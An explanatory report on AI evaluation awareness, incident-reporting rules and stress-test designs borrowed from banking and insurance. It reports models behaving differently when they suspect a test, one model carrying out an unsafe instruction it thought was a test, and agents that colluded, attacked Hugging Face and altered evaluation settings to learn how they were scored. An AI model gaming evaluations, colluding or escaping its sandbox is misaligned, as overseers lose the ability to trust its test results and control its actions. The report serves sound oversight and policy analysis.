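Models have become good at noticing when they are being tested, even if the questions are secret. Tests often have a tidier setting or a more obvious temptation than ordinary work. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.

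In 2025, Needham and colleagues found values of up to 0.83, though on a different set of records. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that among models with downloadable weights, larger ones were better at detecting tests. Models will therefore probably recognize tests more often as they improve.

Models also mistake real work for a test. Li and colleagues had six models judge whether real coding sessions were tests, and the models said they were about half the time. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, it would also behave better in some of its real work, so the test result is less misleading than it first appears.

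It is easier for a model to tell a test from real use when asked than to think of the possibility unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an evaluation group, which found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in its reasoning that it might be under test in up to a third of runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. These are minimum figures because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models it studied, a simple statistical method could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal signals.

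How often models suspect a test also depends heavily on the kind of test. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks involving robots. Where the reasoning was visible, the models suspected a test in 19 percent of single exchanges, but in only 6 percent of the episodes in which they controlled a robot step by step.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 percent of the others. If both rates held generally, a test would understate the model's unsafe rate more the more often the model was suspicious. If it were suspicious in 20 percent of episodes, the measured rate would be 36 percent instead of 39, and if it were suspicious in 80 percent, the measured rate would be 27. But the model may have been most suspicious when the danger was most obvious, and it might have refused those tasks anyway. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no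 systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test, considered that it might be supposed to refuse, and then carried out the unsafe instruction.

Experiments that change a model's internal signals give better evidence of cause. Li and colleagues cite several in which altering the signals linked to recognising a test also changed safety-related behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises a related doubt about safety training. After OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to misbehave covertly, the measured misbehaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation. As with a bank's window dressing, part of the improvement might therefore appear only under test.

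A regulator can't correct for this by marking every score down, because some scores may already be too low. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety scores may become "optimistic upper bounds". But Li and colleagues note that a model might also behave worse under test, because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model may also underperform on a test of ability. The size and direction of the error have to be measured for each model and kind of test.

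### Model tests and emergency preparation

All these studies concern what models can do and how they behave. There is less evidence on whether a company could withdraw a faulty model outside working hours, warn thousands of deployers or pay for the harm. The most useful evidence would compare how a company performs in an exercise it expects with how it handles a surprise exercise or a real incident.

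Evidence from benchmarks may also overstate how much companies would tailor their emergency plans to a known scenario. A developer can run a benchmark hundreds of times and win customers with a slightly higher score. An emergency exercise is harder to repeat because it takes up senior staff's time, and a good result is less likely to win customers because the public may never hear about it.

Both kinds of preparation are involved when a company's emergency plan relies on a model test. Suppose attackers send a malicious instruction to AI agents at 1,000 deployers, and the developer must estimate how many will obey. On a test the model has seen before, it refuses 96 percent of such instructions, so the developer plans for 40 compromised customers. If the model refuses only 80 percent of slightly different instructions, 200 customers will be compromised, five times as many as the developer planned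 for. That drop of 16 percentage points is about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro's on the altered programming tasks.

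## Incident scenarios in current AI rules and company plans

AI companies' emergency plans are now based partly on risks and events set out in law. A rule can name a risk category, a broad kind of harm that a company must consider. It can set a reporting trigger, an event that the company must report to the authorities once it has happened. Or it can prescribe a scenario, which is the only one of the three that requires a company to work out beforehand how it would fare in a particular event. For an insurer, "windstorm" is a risk category, a storm loss above £10 million could be a reporting trigger, and the $134 billion hurricane in Miami-Dade County is a prescribed scenario.

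The main rules for advanced AI in the European Union, California and New York contain many risk categories and reporting triggers, but no scenario that every company must rehearse.

### Scenarios that companies write themselves

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers companies whose models are powerful enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the law (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026).

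Every signatory must examine four risks: that its model might help someone build or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; that it might help someone carry out large cyber attacks; that it might manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale; and that people might lose control of it and be unable to reliably direct, modify or shut it down. The company must also look for other risks, starting from five broad types, such as threats to public health, and considering past incidents and near misses.

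For each risk, the company develops "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" and decides how many to write and how detailed to make them. It uses them to model how the harm might happen, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. It may release the AI model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office before release.

The EU already requires scenario analysis, but each company chooses its own scenarios. One company might study a model that copies itself to an outside server, while another studies an agent that ignores an order to stop. Both would have covered loss of control, but the AI Office could not compare their estimates or add them up. Because the code prescribes no single event, it doesn't encourage companies to prepare for that event and neglect others. Letting companies choose doesn't guarantee variety, though. American nuclear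 plants wrote their own exercises, and nearly all of them ended up with the same script.

The code also gives companies a small reason to keep their scenarios vague. A company can skip some work, including outside evaluation, if a new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. One condition is that the company foresees no materially different scenario for the new model. "The model helps a hacker" fits both models equally well, while a scenario that specifies a power grid and a three-day outage might not. Other conditions limit this loophole. For example, the new model must not score noticeably higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks.

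The code's reporting triggers are more exact. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

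To meet a two-day deadline, a company needs someone who can recognise the event, decide that it must be reported and write the report, so the deadline may lead some companies to practise these steps. This would prepare them to notify the AI Office, but notification is a small part of responding to an event such as a power grid failure.

### Reporting triggers in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyber attack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful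 human supervision.

A developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out doesn't count.

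The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Most of these triggers require actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, is not reportable until somebody gets hurt. The legislators chose this deliberately. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists, among the amendments to the bill, one that limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". This spares developers and officials many false alarms, but the state may hear about a theft too late to do anything.

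The words "single incident" leave another gap. If an unsupervised agent stole $10 million from each of 200 companies, the losses would total $2 billion, but each theft would fall far below the threshold if it counted as a separate incident.

SB 53 requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The law does not specify any incident that the plan must be able to handle.

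New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories, as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it has occurred. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new state office will be able to add reporting requirements and, from 2028, will publish anonymised information about incidents.

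### AI in China's emergency planning

China includes AI incidents in its general emergency planning. Zhang and colleagues report that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 put AI security on the same list for monitoring and prevention as earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued a guide to emergencies for companies that offer generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyber attacks and tampering with models, and grades them by four levels of severity.

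The guide covers an emergency from preparation through early warning and response to recovery, and recommends that companies review their own performance afterwards. It is closer to an emergency-response manual than anything in the American laws. Zhang and colleagues still consider China's preparation for AI emergencies underdeveloped, because most of its rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. A category like "model tampering" also omits details a rehearsal would need, such as how many customers have the altered model and how long it has been running.

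### Ten incidents and eight criteria

If a reporting trigger misses an incident, the authorities may never respond to it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether such triggers would catch real incidents, so they were testing rules and not companies. They drew on AI laws and on older rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, and reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

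1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these calls for immediate escalation, whether or not harm has followed.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that the assessor should judge them together?
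5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

An incident ends up in one of three groups: "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if countries should share information or offer help, and "discard" if it needs no international response.

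| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualised fake images of real people, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funds influence campaigns that use AI | Escalate |
| A network of over 280 websites plants Russian disinformation in chatbots' training data | Escalate |
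| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves its database open | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged ricin plot that may have involved AI | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn the authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |

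The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI had played an obvious part, such as the espionage. They worked less well on harm that accumulates. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single conversation would count as an international incident, and the problem qualified only because the fourth criterion let the assessors consider all the conversations together. The fake images qualified in the same way.

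Even then, the result is less convincing than it looks in the table. Gomez and colleagues report that neither the images nor the psychological harm met the scale's numerical description of level 4 in any single category of harm. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the framework has no way to combine them, so someone who applied the scale strictly would have missed both incidents.

The discarded cases show a problem with the order of the criteria. A case in which AI helps with a chemical or biological weapon should be escalated immediately, but nobody had confirmed that AI contributed to the ricin plot, so that case failed the first criterion. A trigger meant to work before any harm occurs may therefore have to wait for an investigation. In the school shooting, AI was a possible source of warning and not a cause, so discarding the case was correct by the framework's own logic.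 But a company could still practise deciding whether to call the police about a user.

Gomez and colleagues trace missed incidents to four features of current rules. They give examples from other fields where regulators have done better:

- Many triggers require confirmed harm, although the developer may be the only one who can see the danger and has little reason to report it. Countries must tell the World Health Organization about any case of smallpox, however few people are ill.
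- Rules usually assess incidents one at a time. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act makes financial firms combine computer failures that share a root cause.
- Some thresholds are too vague for a developer to measure, such as an infringement of fundamental rights, while SB 53's figures are exact but so high that they leave out incidents of moderate severity.
- The rules expect an incident to have a beginning and an end, which psychological harm across millions of conversations does not.

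For this last kind of harm, they propose agreeing on a tolerable rate and escalating when the harm exceeds it, much as banks monitor fraud losses. Companies would first have to define the harm the same way and measure it continuously.

Their criticism of SB 53 slightly understates the problem. For stolen weights, they cite the part of the law that protects whistleblowers, and they count property damage among the relevant harms. But the definition that governs reporting mentions only death and bodily injury. The EU code does better here than the underlying law they criticise, because the code's wording makes the theft of a model's weights a reportable breach in itself.

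The study is small, and the same researchers designed the criteria and judged the results. They acknowledge that other assessors might have decided some cases differently, and suggest exercises with several organisations as a check. They also tested the criteria only on incidents that somebody had already thought worth recording. A framework that escalated every case would have missed none of these incidents, so the test can't show how many false alarms the criteria would cause in ordinary use.

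### OpenAI's thresholds and response plans

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the research institute RAND in July 2025, found that the industry had no clear threshold for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that developers write escalation procedures and hold regular training exercises. That December, 36 experts from governments, companies and elsewhere met in London to discuss serious AI incidents. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's summary of the meeting, includes the heading "Response capacity exists on paper only".

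OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, combines the European and American rules. It covers the four risks in the EU code and uses California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. It sets tiers of model ability for three of the risks. A model reaches the top cyber tier, for example, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

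These tiers are thresholds for a model's abilities that help OpenAI decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. A model can cross a threshold without anything going wrong, and an incident can involve a model in a low tier. OpenAI has a separate response plan for incidents. Staff assess a possible incident, judge its severity, contain it, look for the root cause and check whether they must report it. The public description includes no incidents that the response team must practise for and no target for how fast the team should act. OpenAI may well hold private drills, but outsiders can't tell from this document.

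OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents broke into another company's systems that July. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI restricted models' network access and permissions in August and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a form of trial-and-error training. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should need structured safety documents before continuing any such run with its most advanced models. Its guidelines cover how to investigate incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

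OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and has a separate part on incident response and disclosure. OpenAI now trains its models offline. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

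The 35 seconds start only once somebody has decided to stop the model. If staff take 20 minutes to notice an alert, understand it and get approval, the halt accounts for less than 3 percent of the total response time. A drill would measure how long those earlier steps take. The system covers OpenAI's research computers, so it would not help a hospital that needed to withdraw a faulty model from its wards.

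OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test its containment. This is the closest thing to a standing drill in its published plans, and it can run far more often than any exercise with people. But it reveals little about what staff would do after a model escaped. These measures also deal mainly with the kind of incident OpenAI has just had, much as Lloyd's added a scenario of a bomb in Manhattan after the 2001 attacks.

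### Companies that use AI

Nearly all these duties fall on developers. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a bank or hospital that only uses a model does not have to report incidents or plan for them, and the EU code applies only to companies that provide models. Yet a deployer is often the first to see the harm, and the developer and deployer can each plausibly blame the other for it. The Future Society notes that confidentiality clauses usually stop developers, who understand how a model behaves, and deployers, who see its effects, from sharing what they know.

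Financial firms that deploy AI already face prescribed scenarios of other kinds, and in 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests. Such a test might have every bank estimate its losses if a widely used model failed for two days. Existing exercises cover part of this, since a bank that has practised for a cyber attack has some idea how to work without its computers. It may be less prepared for a model that gives wrong answers while the computers keep running, because staff would have no obvious sign that they should stop using it.

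### The break-in at Hugging Face

A fairer check is to list which parts of the event appear in texts written before it, since hindsight makes it easy to find a warning in an old document. The EU code dates from July 2025, SB 53 from September 2025 and OpenAI's framework from May 2026.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents later ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers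 and changed evaluation settings.

The lists included some of this. SB 53 names unsupervised cyber attacks, and all three texts name loss of control. The EU code also lists "colluding" with other AI systems as a source of risk, and it recommends isolated computing environments (sandboxes) to stop models from escaping with their own weights. OpenAI's risk tiers describe what one model can do and do not mention large groups of agents. Its framework also applies mainly to models the company has released, although it covers some risks from models in internal use.

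No list described hundreds of agents that organise themselves to find out how a test is marked. The EU code's description of cyber risk is mostly about people who use a model to attack someone, so a company that based its scenarios on it would probably have imagined a human attacker.

The EU and California reporting rules would have treated this incident differently. The EU code's wording calls for a report within five days for a serious breach of this kind. In California, a break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage is reportable only under the category for deception. That category excludes evaluations designed to bring out the behaviour, and lawyers could dispute whether an evaluation of hacking skills is designed to make agents deceive their developer. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards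 (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The older texts support the claim that an escape from a sandbox was foreseeable, but they give much less support for the claim that agents' cooperation on such a scale was.

### The theft from Binance

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). Futurism reported that month that Binance's investigation had found sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of its own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps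 needed no AI.

The loss was more than six times SB 53's threshold, and the law counts intangible property, which should include cryptocurrency. But the law addresses models that act without human supervision or evade control, and people directed this attack. It also excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Even if the theft qualified, only the developer of the model behind the tool would have to report it, and only if the model was powerful enough for the law to cover. Binance, as a deployer, would not have to report the theft under SB 53.

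| Element | EU code, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 | OpenAI's framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attack a company unsupervised | In general terms | Yes, above the harm threshold | Yes, above the harm threshold |
| Agents cooperate with one another | Yes, as a source of risk | No | Not in its risk tiers |
| The attack begins inside a test | Partly, through rules on sandboxes | Partly, with an exception for some evaluations | Partly, for some internal uses |
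| Hackers take over the victim's own AI tool | No | No | No |

A list of scenarios based on these texts in early 2026 would therefore have included an AI-driven cyber attack and perhaps a model escaping from its sandbox, but probably not an attack through a customer's own AI tool. Of the rules discussed here, China's guide comes closest to covering such an attack because it has a category for tampering with models, but an attacker can hijack a tool without changing the model.

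The broad categories do well in this comparison partly because they are broad. "Cyber offence" would fit almost any hack that involved AI, so its fit with the attack on Hugging Face shows little. A scenario detailed enough to rehearse would have been easier to get wrong, but it could have been useful without matching the event closely. If OpenAI had practised in January for a single agent that escaped from a test and attacked an outside company, its staff would have rehearsed cutting off network access, finding out which systems the agent had reached and telephoning the victim. They would have needed to take the same steps in July, when there were 700 agents instead of one.

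## Test designs meant to keep preparation broad

Supervisors of banks and insurers also want preparation that is useful in more than one kind of disaster, and they have tried several test designs to encourage it. Some tests let each firm identify its own disaster scenario, and others withhold the scenario until the exercise has begun.

### Working backwards from a loss

In 2026, the ECB ran a reverse stress test with 110 banks and published the results in *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*. Each bank had to write a geopolitical scenario that would lower its own CET1 ratio by at least 3 percentage points. It then had to trace how the events would reach its accounts, estimate their effect on its cash position and list its responses. Banks could assume changes in interest rates but not new help from governments.

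The ECB based the 3-point capital loss on past crises. In EU banking sectors that lost capital in a given year over the past 15 to 20 years, the median loss was about 2.25 to 2.5 points. A 3-point loss is therefore severe, but a bank that starts at 16 percent would still have 13, so most banks were looking for an event that would not ruin them.

The banks produced a wide range of scenarios, including wars, sanctions, energy shortages and cyber attacks. About a quarter included a conflict in the Middle East. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran that February, so some banks may have chosen whatever was in the news. But the ECB had asked each bank for the scenario that mattered most to it, not the most likely one. Although banks could choose their own scenarios, in some cases the ECB could see no clear connection between a bank's simulation and the loans most exposed to geopolitical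 risk.

Because the loss is fixed, the supervisor learns most from how severe the event had to be to cause it. Suppose the target is a three-point fall in a bank's capital ratio. If one bank's model shows the ratio falling by a point for every 2 percent drop in national output, the bank reaches the target with a 6 percent drop. If another bank's model shows a point lost for every 5 percent, that bank needs a 15 percent drop, which is a depression. The second bank may be much safer, or its model may understate the effect of a downturn. ECB Banking Supervision found large differences in severity between banks and gave the same two explanations. A reverse test is also easiest to game at this point, because a bank that wants to look safe can use a model that understates losses and report that only an implausibly severe event could hurt it.

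The most useful results concerned the banks' responses. Fifty-nine percent planned to suspend or cut dividends, half would reduce or stop new business, and 40 percent, or 44 of the 110 banks, would sell loans or other assets. Each plan looked reasonable by itself, but if all 44 banks tried to sell in the same crisis, they would struggle to find buyers at the prices they had assumed. The ECB had to collect all the plans to see that the banks had planned similar responses to the different disasters they imagined.

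The exercise also showed that many banks treat a loss of capital and a loss of cash as separate problems, although the two have usually occurred together in past crises. The median liquidity coverage ratio fell only from 186 to 163 percent, and several banks projected hardly any strain.

The ECB said it would not use the results to change the extra capital that it advises banks to hold. Poor work could still count against a bank in the yearly review of its governance, which could raise its capital requirement. A bank therefore has little to gain from making its disaster look mild and may be penalised for careless work. The exercise added little work because it replaced a reverse test that banks would otherwise have had to run themselves. None of this shows that the banks are now better prepared for a wider range of events, since the ECB assessed what they wrote and has no earlier exercise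 of the same kind to compare it with.

### Three weeks of unseen events

The insurers in the PRA's dynamic test of May 2026 did not know the events in advance, but they knew a good deal about the test. In a July 2025 statement, the Bank of England had announced the month it would start and invited them to a workshop on logistics. In Insurance Post's *Big Interview* (2026), published on the opening day, Shoib Khan, the PRA's director of insurance supervision, said that the PRA had explained how and when it would release the events and when firms would have to reply. He also named the broad types of event: an economic shock, a natural catastrophe and cyber attacks. He compared the exercise to a fire drill and said that even some of his own superiors did not know the details.

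The events stayed secret, but some were of a familiar kind. Lloyd's Market Association's *Risk, Sustainability and Climate Risk Update, Q2 2026* (2026) lists a global market downturn, a cyber attack that stopped factories, an earthquake and tsunami in the Pacific Northwest, an Atlantic hurricane, a British windstorm and trouble collecting money from reinsurers. Lloyd's syndicates have estimated hurricane losses for decades, but they had less practice with cyber attacks that stop factories, or with five or six disasters in three weeks.

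The PRA published its findings on 23 November. According to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026), none of the 25 insurers fell below its capital requirement. The sector held £183 for every £100 of required capital before the market downturn and £158 after it, the largest drop from any event. Reinsurance covered about 72 percent of the insured losses. If reinsurers had paid only four fifths of what the insurers expected, the insurers' own share of each £100 of losses would have risen from £28 to about £42. Some insurers shared their reinsurance with other companies in the same group and could not be sure how much would be left for them.

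Insurers' estimates of the cyber losses varied considerably, and many rested on judgement. Hughes (2026), in *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps*, also reported weaknesses in the cyber data. A paper exercise could have revealed these problems too, but the live phase added information about how firms behaved. Business Quarter reports that insurers generally managed the crisis better if they called in specialists early, assigned clear responsibilities and revised their assumptions as news arrived. These habits would help in almost any disaster.

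The consultancy KPMG (2026) observed that firms that had held dry runs seemed to sort out roles better and have more confidence in their early figures. The firms could not have rehearsed the actual events, so this fits the prediction that secrecy pushes firms towards general preparation. The evidence is weak, because KPMG gives no numbers and sells help with dry runs, and well-run insurers are more likely to hold them.

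Hiding the events did not stop firms from working on them together. The Lloyd's Market Association held three meetings for risk officers and actuaries before the live phase and four during it, where they could discuss anything unclear. Verisk's *DyGIST 2026* (2026) shows that the modelling company posted material for participants on the days of at least some of the injects. Firms would talk to one another and to their modellers in a real crisis, so this was reasonable. But if many insurers take their first estimate from the same supplier, their agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

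Several firms also set up proxy boards to stand in for their directors, because the PRA had told them not to hold formal board meetings. This kept costs down but left open whether the real directors would agree to inject capital at short notice. KPMG points out that insurers had no market data to work with and did not have to deal with worried policyholders.

The test still placed a heavy burden on insurers. *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test* (Seers and Tinson, 2026) cites industry sources who said that some firms had cancelled staff leave and brought in technical experts at short notice. That suggests another limit of the test. The PRA saw how insurers cope when they are fully staffed and expecting a disaster, but a real one could come without warning in late August, when many staff are on holiday.

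Nafisah Hussain of the International Underwriting Association, a trade body, objected that so many disasters in such a short time were very unlikely. She is right, since five independent disasters that each strike once in a hundred years would all strike in the same year only once in ten billion years. This would be a serious fault in a capital requirement, but it matters less in a rehearsal. Setting the disasters close together lets the supervisor see whether a firm can handle a second problem before it has finished with the first, and it costs less than running five separate exercises.

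The PRA has no plans for another general insurance test before 2029, though it expects insurers to consider running dynamic exercises themselves. By then, many of the people who took part will have changed jobs. If the PRA ran the test every year, participants would remember the lessons better, but firms would start to learn what kinds of events it tends to send.

### A broker goes silent

Lloyd's runs a smaller operational exercise every year for its managing agents. In the latest published exercise (Lloyd's, 2026), a cyber attack disabled a large broker, a firm that brings customers to the market and passes on their claims. The scenario covered four simulated weeks in six phases. First the broker stopped answering. Then the market cut it off to contain the malware, and the broker's staff began sending texts asking for urgent payments to go through personal email accounts. At each phase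 the managing agents answered questions, such as whether they would disconnect the broker and what proof they would need before reconnecting it.

Participants can know the theme of this exercise well in advance. Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA Operational Resilience Committee Minutes 18 February 2026* (2026) show that a committee of the association already knew the 2026 exercise would involve LIMOSS, which provides services to the whole market. If Lloyd's held the exercise in November, as it did in 2025, that left nine months to prepare for one supplier's failure. Lloyd's also invites participants to help plan the next exercise, which probably makes the scenario more realistic but makes their response to it less realistic.

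Even so, the broker exercise exposed a gap in preparation. Ninety-six percent of participants said their crisis plans covered the failure of critical outside companies, but Lloyd's concluded that many had built their plans and tests around IT suppliers and had given less thought to brokers. Some had written instructions for disconnecting an IT supplier but none for disconnecting a broker, and in many cases nobody had tried the instructions out. Lloyd's does not trace this to any earlier test, so the exercise is evidence of narrow preparation but not of its cause.

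Most managing agents expected to keep their important services running within the limits they had set for disruption. However, they were assessing themselves and did not have to operate the workarounds they described. Many admitted that paper files and face-to-face meetings would not be enough in a long outage or if several brokers failed together.

An exercise can test whether firms depend on a single workaround by making that workaround unavailable. In April 2026 the Lloyd's Market Association ran an exercise in which firms lost a shared system for managing claims. Crowe, the consulting firm that designed the exercise, added an outage at the market service that firms would normally have used instead. A firm that had prepared only one fallback then had to think of another. Organisers can do this only if they know the fallback, so they need to read firms' plans first.

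### Exploratory scenarios

The Federal Reserve has run exploratory scenarios, which carry no capital requirement, alongside its annual test. These included a market shock for the largest banks in 2023 and several more scenarios in 2024. The Bank of England uses exploratory scenarios to study the financial system as a whole. In October 2026 it was testing private markets and considering a test of AI's effect on finance, according to Rees's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The PRA also called its dynamic test exploratory in the Bank of England's *Update on the Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2024).

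When little depends on a test's results, an authority can use it to ask about risks that it does not yet know how to measure. The PRA's 2025 test of life insurers had a core scenario, built around falls in interest rates, shares and property, as well as exploratory scenarios. Hymans Robertson's *Under Pressure* (2025) explains that these covered heavy investment in one type of asset and a newer form of reinsurance. The PRA published each firm's result for the core scenario but only industry totals for the exploratory ones, because firms could not yet assess the newer risks consistently. It accepted some loss of comparability so that the test could cover more risks.

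If a test result has no consequences for a firm, the firm has little reason to game the test, but it also has less reason to put effort into it. Suppose a thorough search for weaknesses costs an insurer £2 million, while filling in the form with a quick estimate costs £200,000. Without consequences, the insurer will pay for the search only if it expects to learn something worth at least £1.8 million to it. Low stakes may also explain why surprise inspections made no detectable difference in Danish hospitals.

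An authority can base the consequences of a test on the quality of a firm's work rather than the size of its loss. An insurer that honestly reports a large loss would then do better than one that reports a small loss it can't explain. The ECB came close to this by letting poor analysis count in its governance review. The PRA's questionnaire after the dynamic test was similar. According to the Lloyd's Market Association, the PRA mainly wanted to know whether firms had made decisions properly and could show credible plans, and was less interested in explanations of their figures. Firms may still game such a test by polishing their minutes and audit trails, but faking a convincing account of how a decision was made is harder than trimming a loss estimate.

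### Drawing from an undisclosed pool

An authority could also write many scenarios, keep them secret and draw a few for each test. With a pool of 20, it can draw three in 1,140 ways. A firm that is ready for only five of the 20 passes all three in just 10 of those ways, so its chance is 10/1140, or about 0.9 percent. If the authority had announced three of those five, the firm would have passed for certain. In general, a firm that is ready for *k* scenarios passes all three with probability

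*k*(*k* − 1)(*k* − 2) / (20 × 19 × 18).

| Scenarios the firm is ready for | Chance of passing all three |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 10.5% |
| 15 | 39.9% |
| 18 | 71.6% |
| 19 | 85.0% |
| 20 | 100% |

The table also shows two problems with requiring a firm to pass all three scenarios. A firm prepared for 18 of the 20 still fails more than a quarter of the time, which would be a harsh basis for a penalty. And a poorly prepared firm has almost no reason to improve. Preparing for a sixth scenario raises its chance of passing by less than one percentage point, while going from 19 to 20 raises a firm's chance by 15 points. The weak firm may give up, as the slower student did when the examiner kept the topics secret. Scoring each scenario separately solves this problem, because each extra scenario a firm prepares for adds 0.15 to the number it expects to pass, however many it has already prepared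 for.

The authority should give every firm the same draw. If each had its own, a lucky firm could look better than a well-prepared one.

None of the bank or insurance tests described so far draws scenarios from a secret pool. The closest example is SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark for AI whose makers keep some of its problems private. A pool contains only events that its writers thought of, so if nobody thought of a flood in Thailand, a firm that passes all 20 scenarios may still be unprepared for one. Supervisors could widen the pool by collecting ideas from reverse stress tests, since 110 banks will together think of events that a small team in Frankfurt or London would miss.

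Firms also learn the scenarios in a pool as the authority uses them. Suppose the authority draws three of the 20 scenarios each year and puts them back. Each scenario has an 85 percent chance of staying unused in any one year, so firms will have seen about 11 after five years and about 16 after ten. A firm that prepares only for scenarios it has already seen would then have about a 14 percent chance of passing all three after five years and a 49 percent chance after ten. To prevent this, the authority would have to retire every scenario it uses and write three new ones a year. It would also need to keep the pool secret from consultants, software suppliers and former staff.

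### Scenarios chosen for what they reveal

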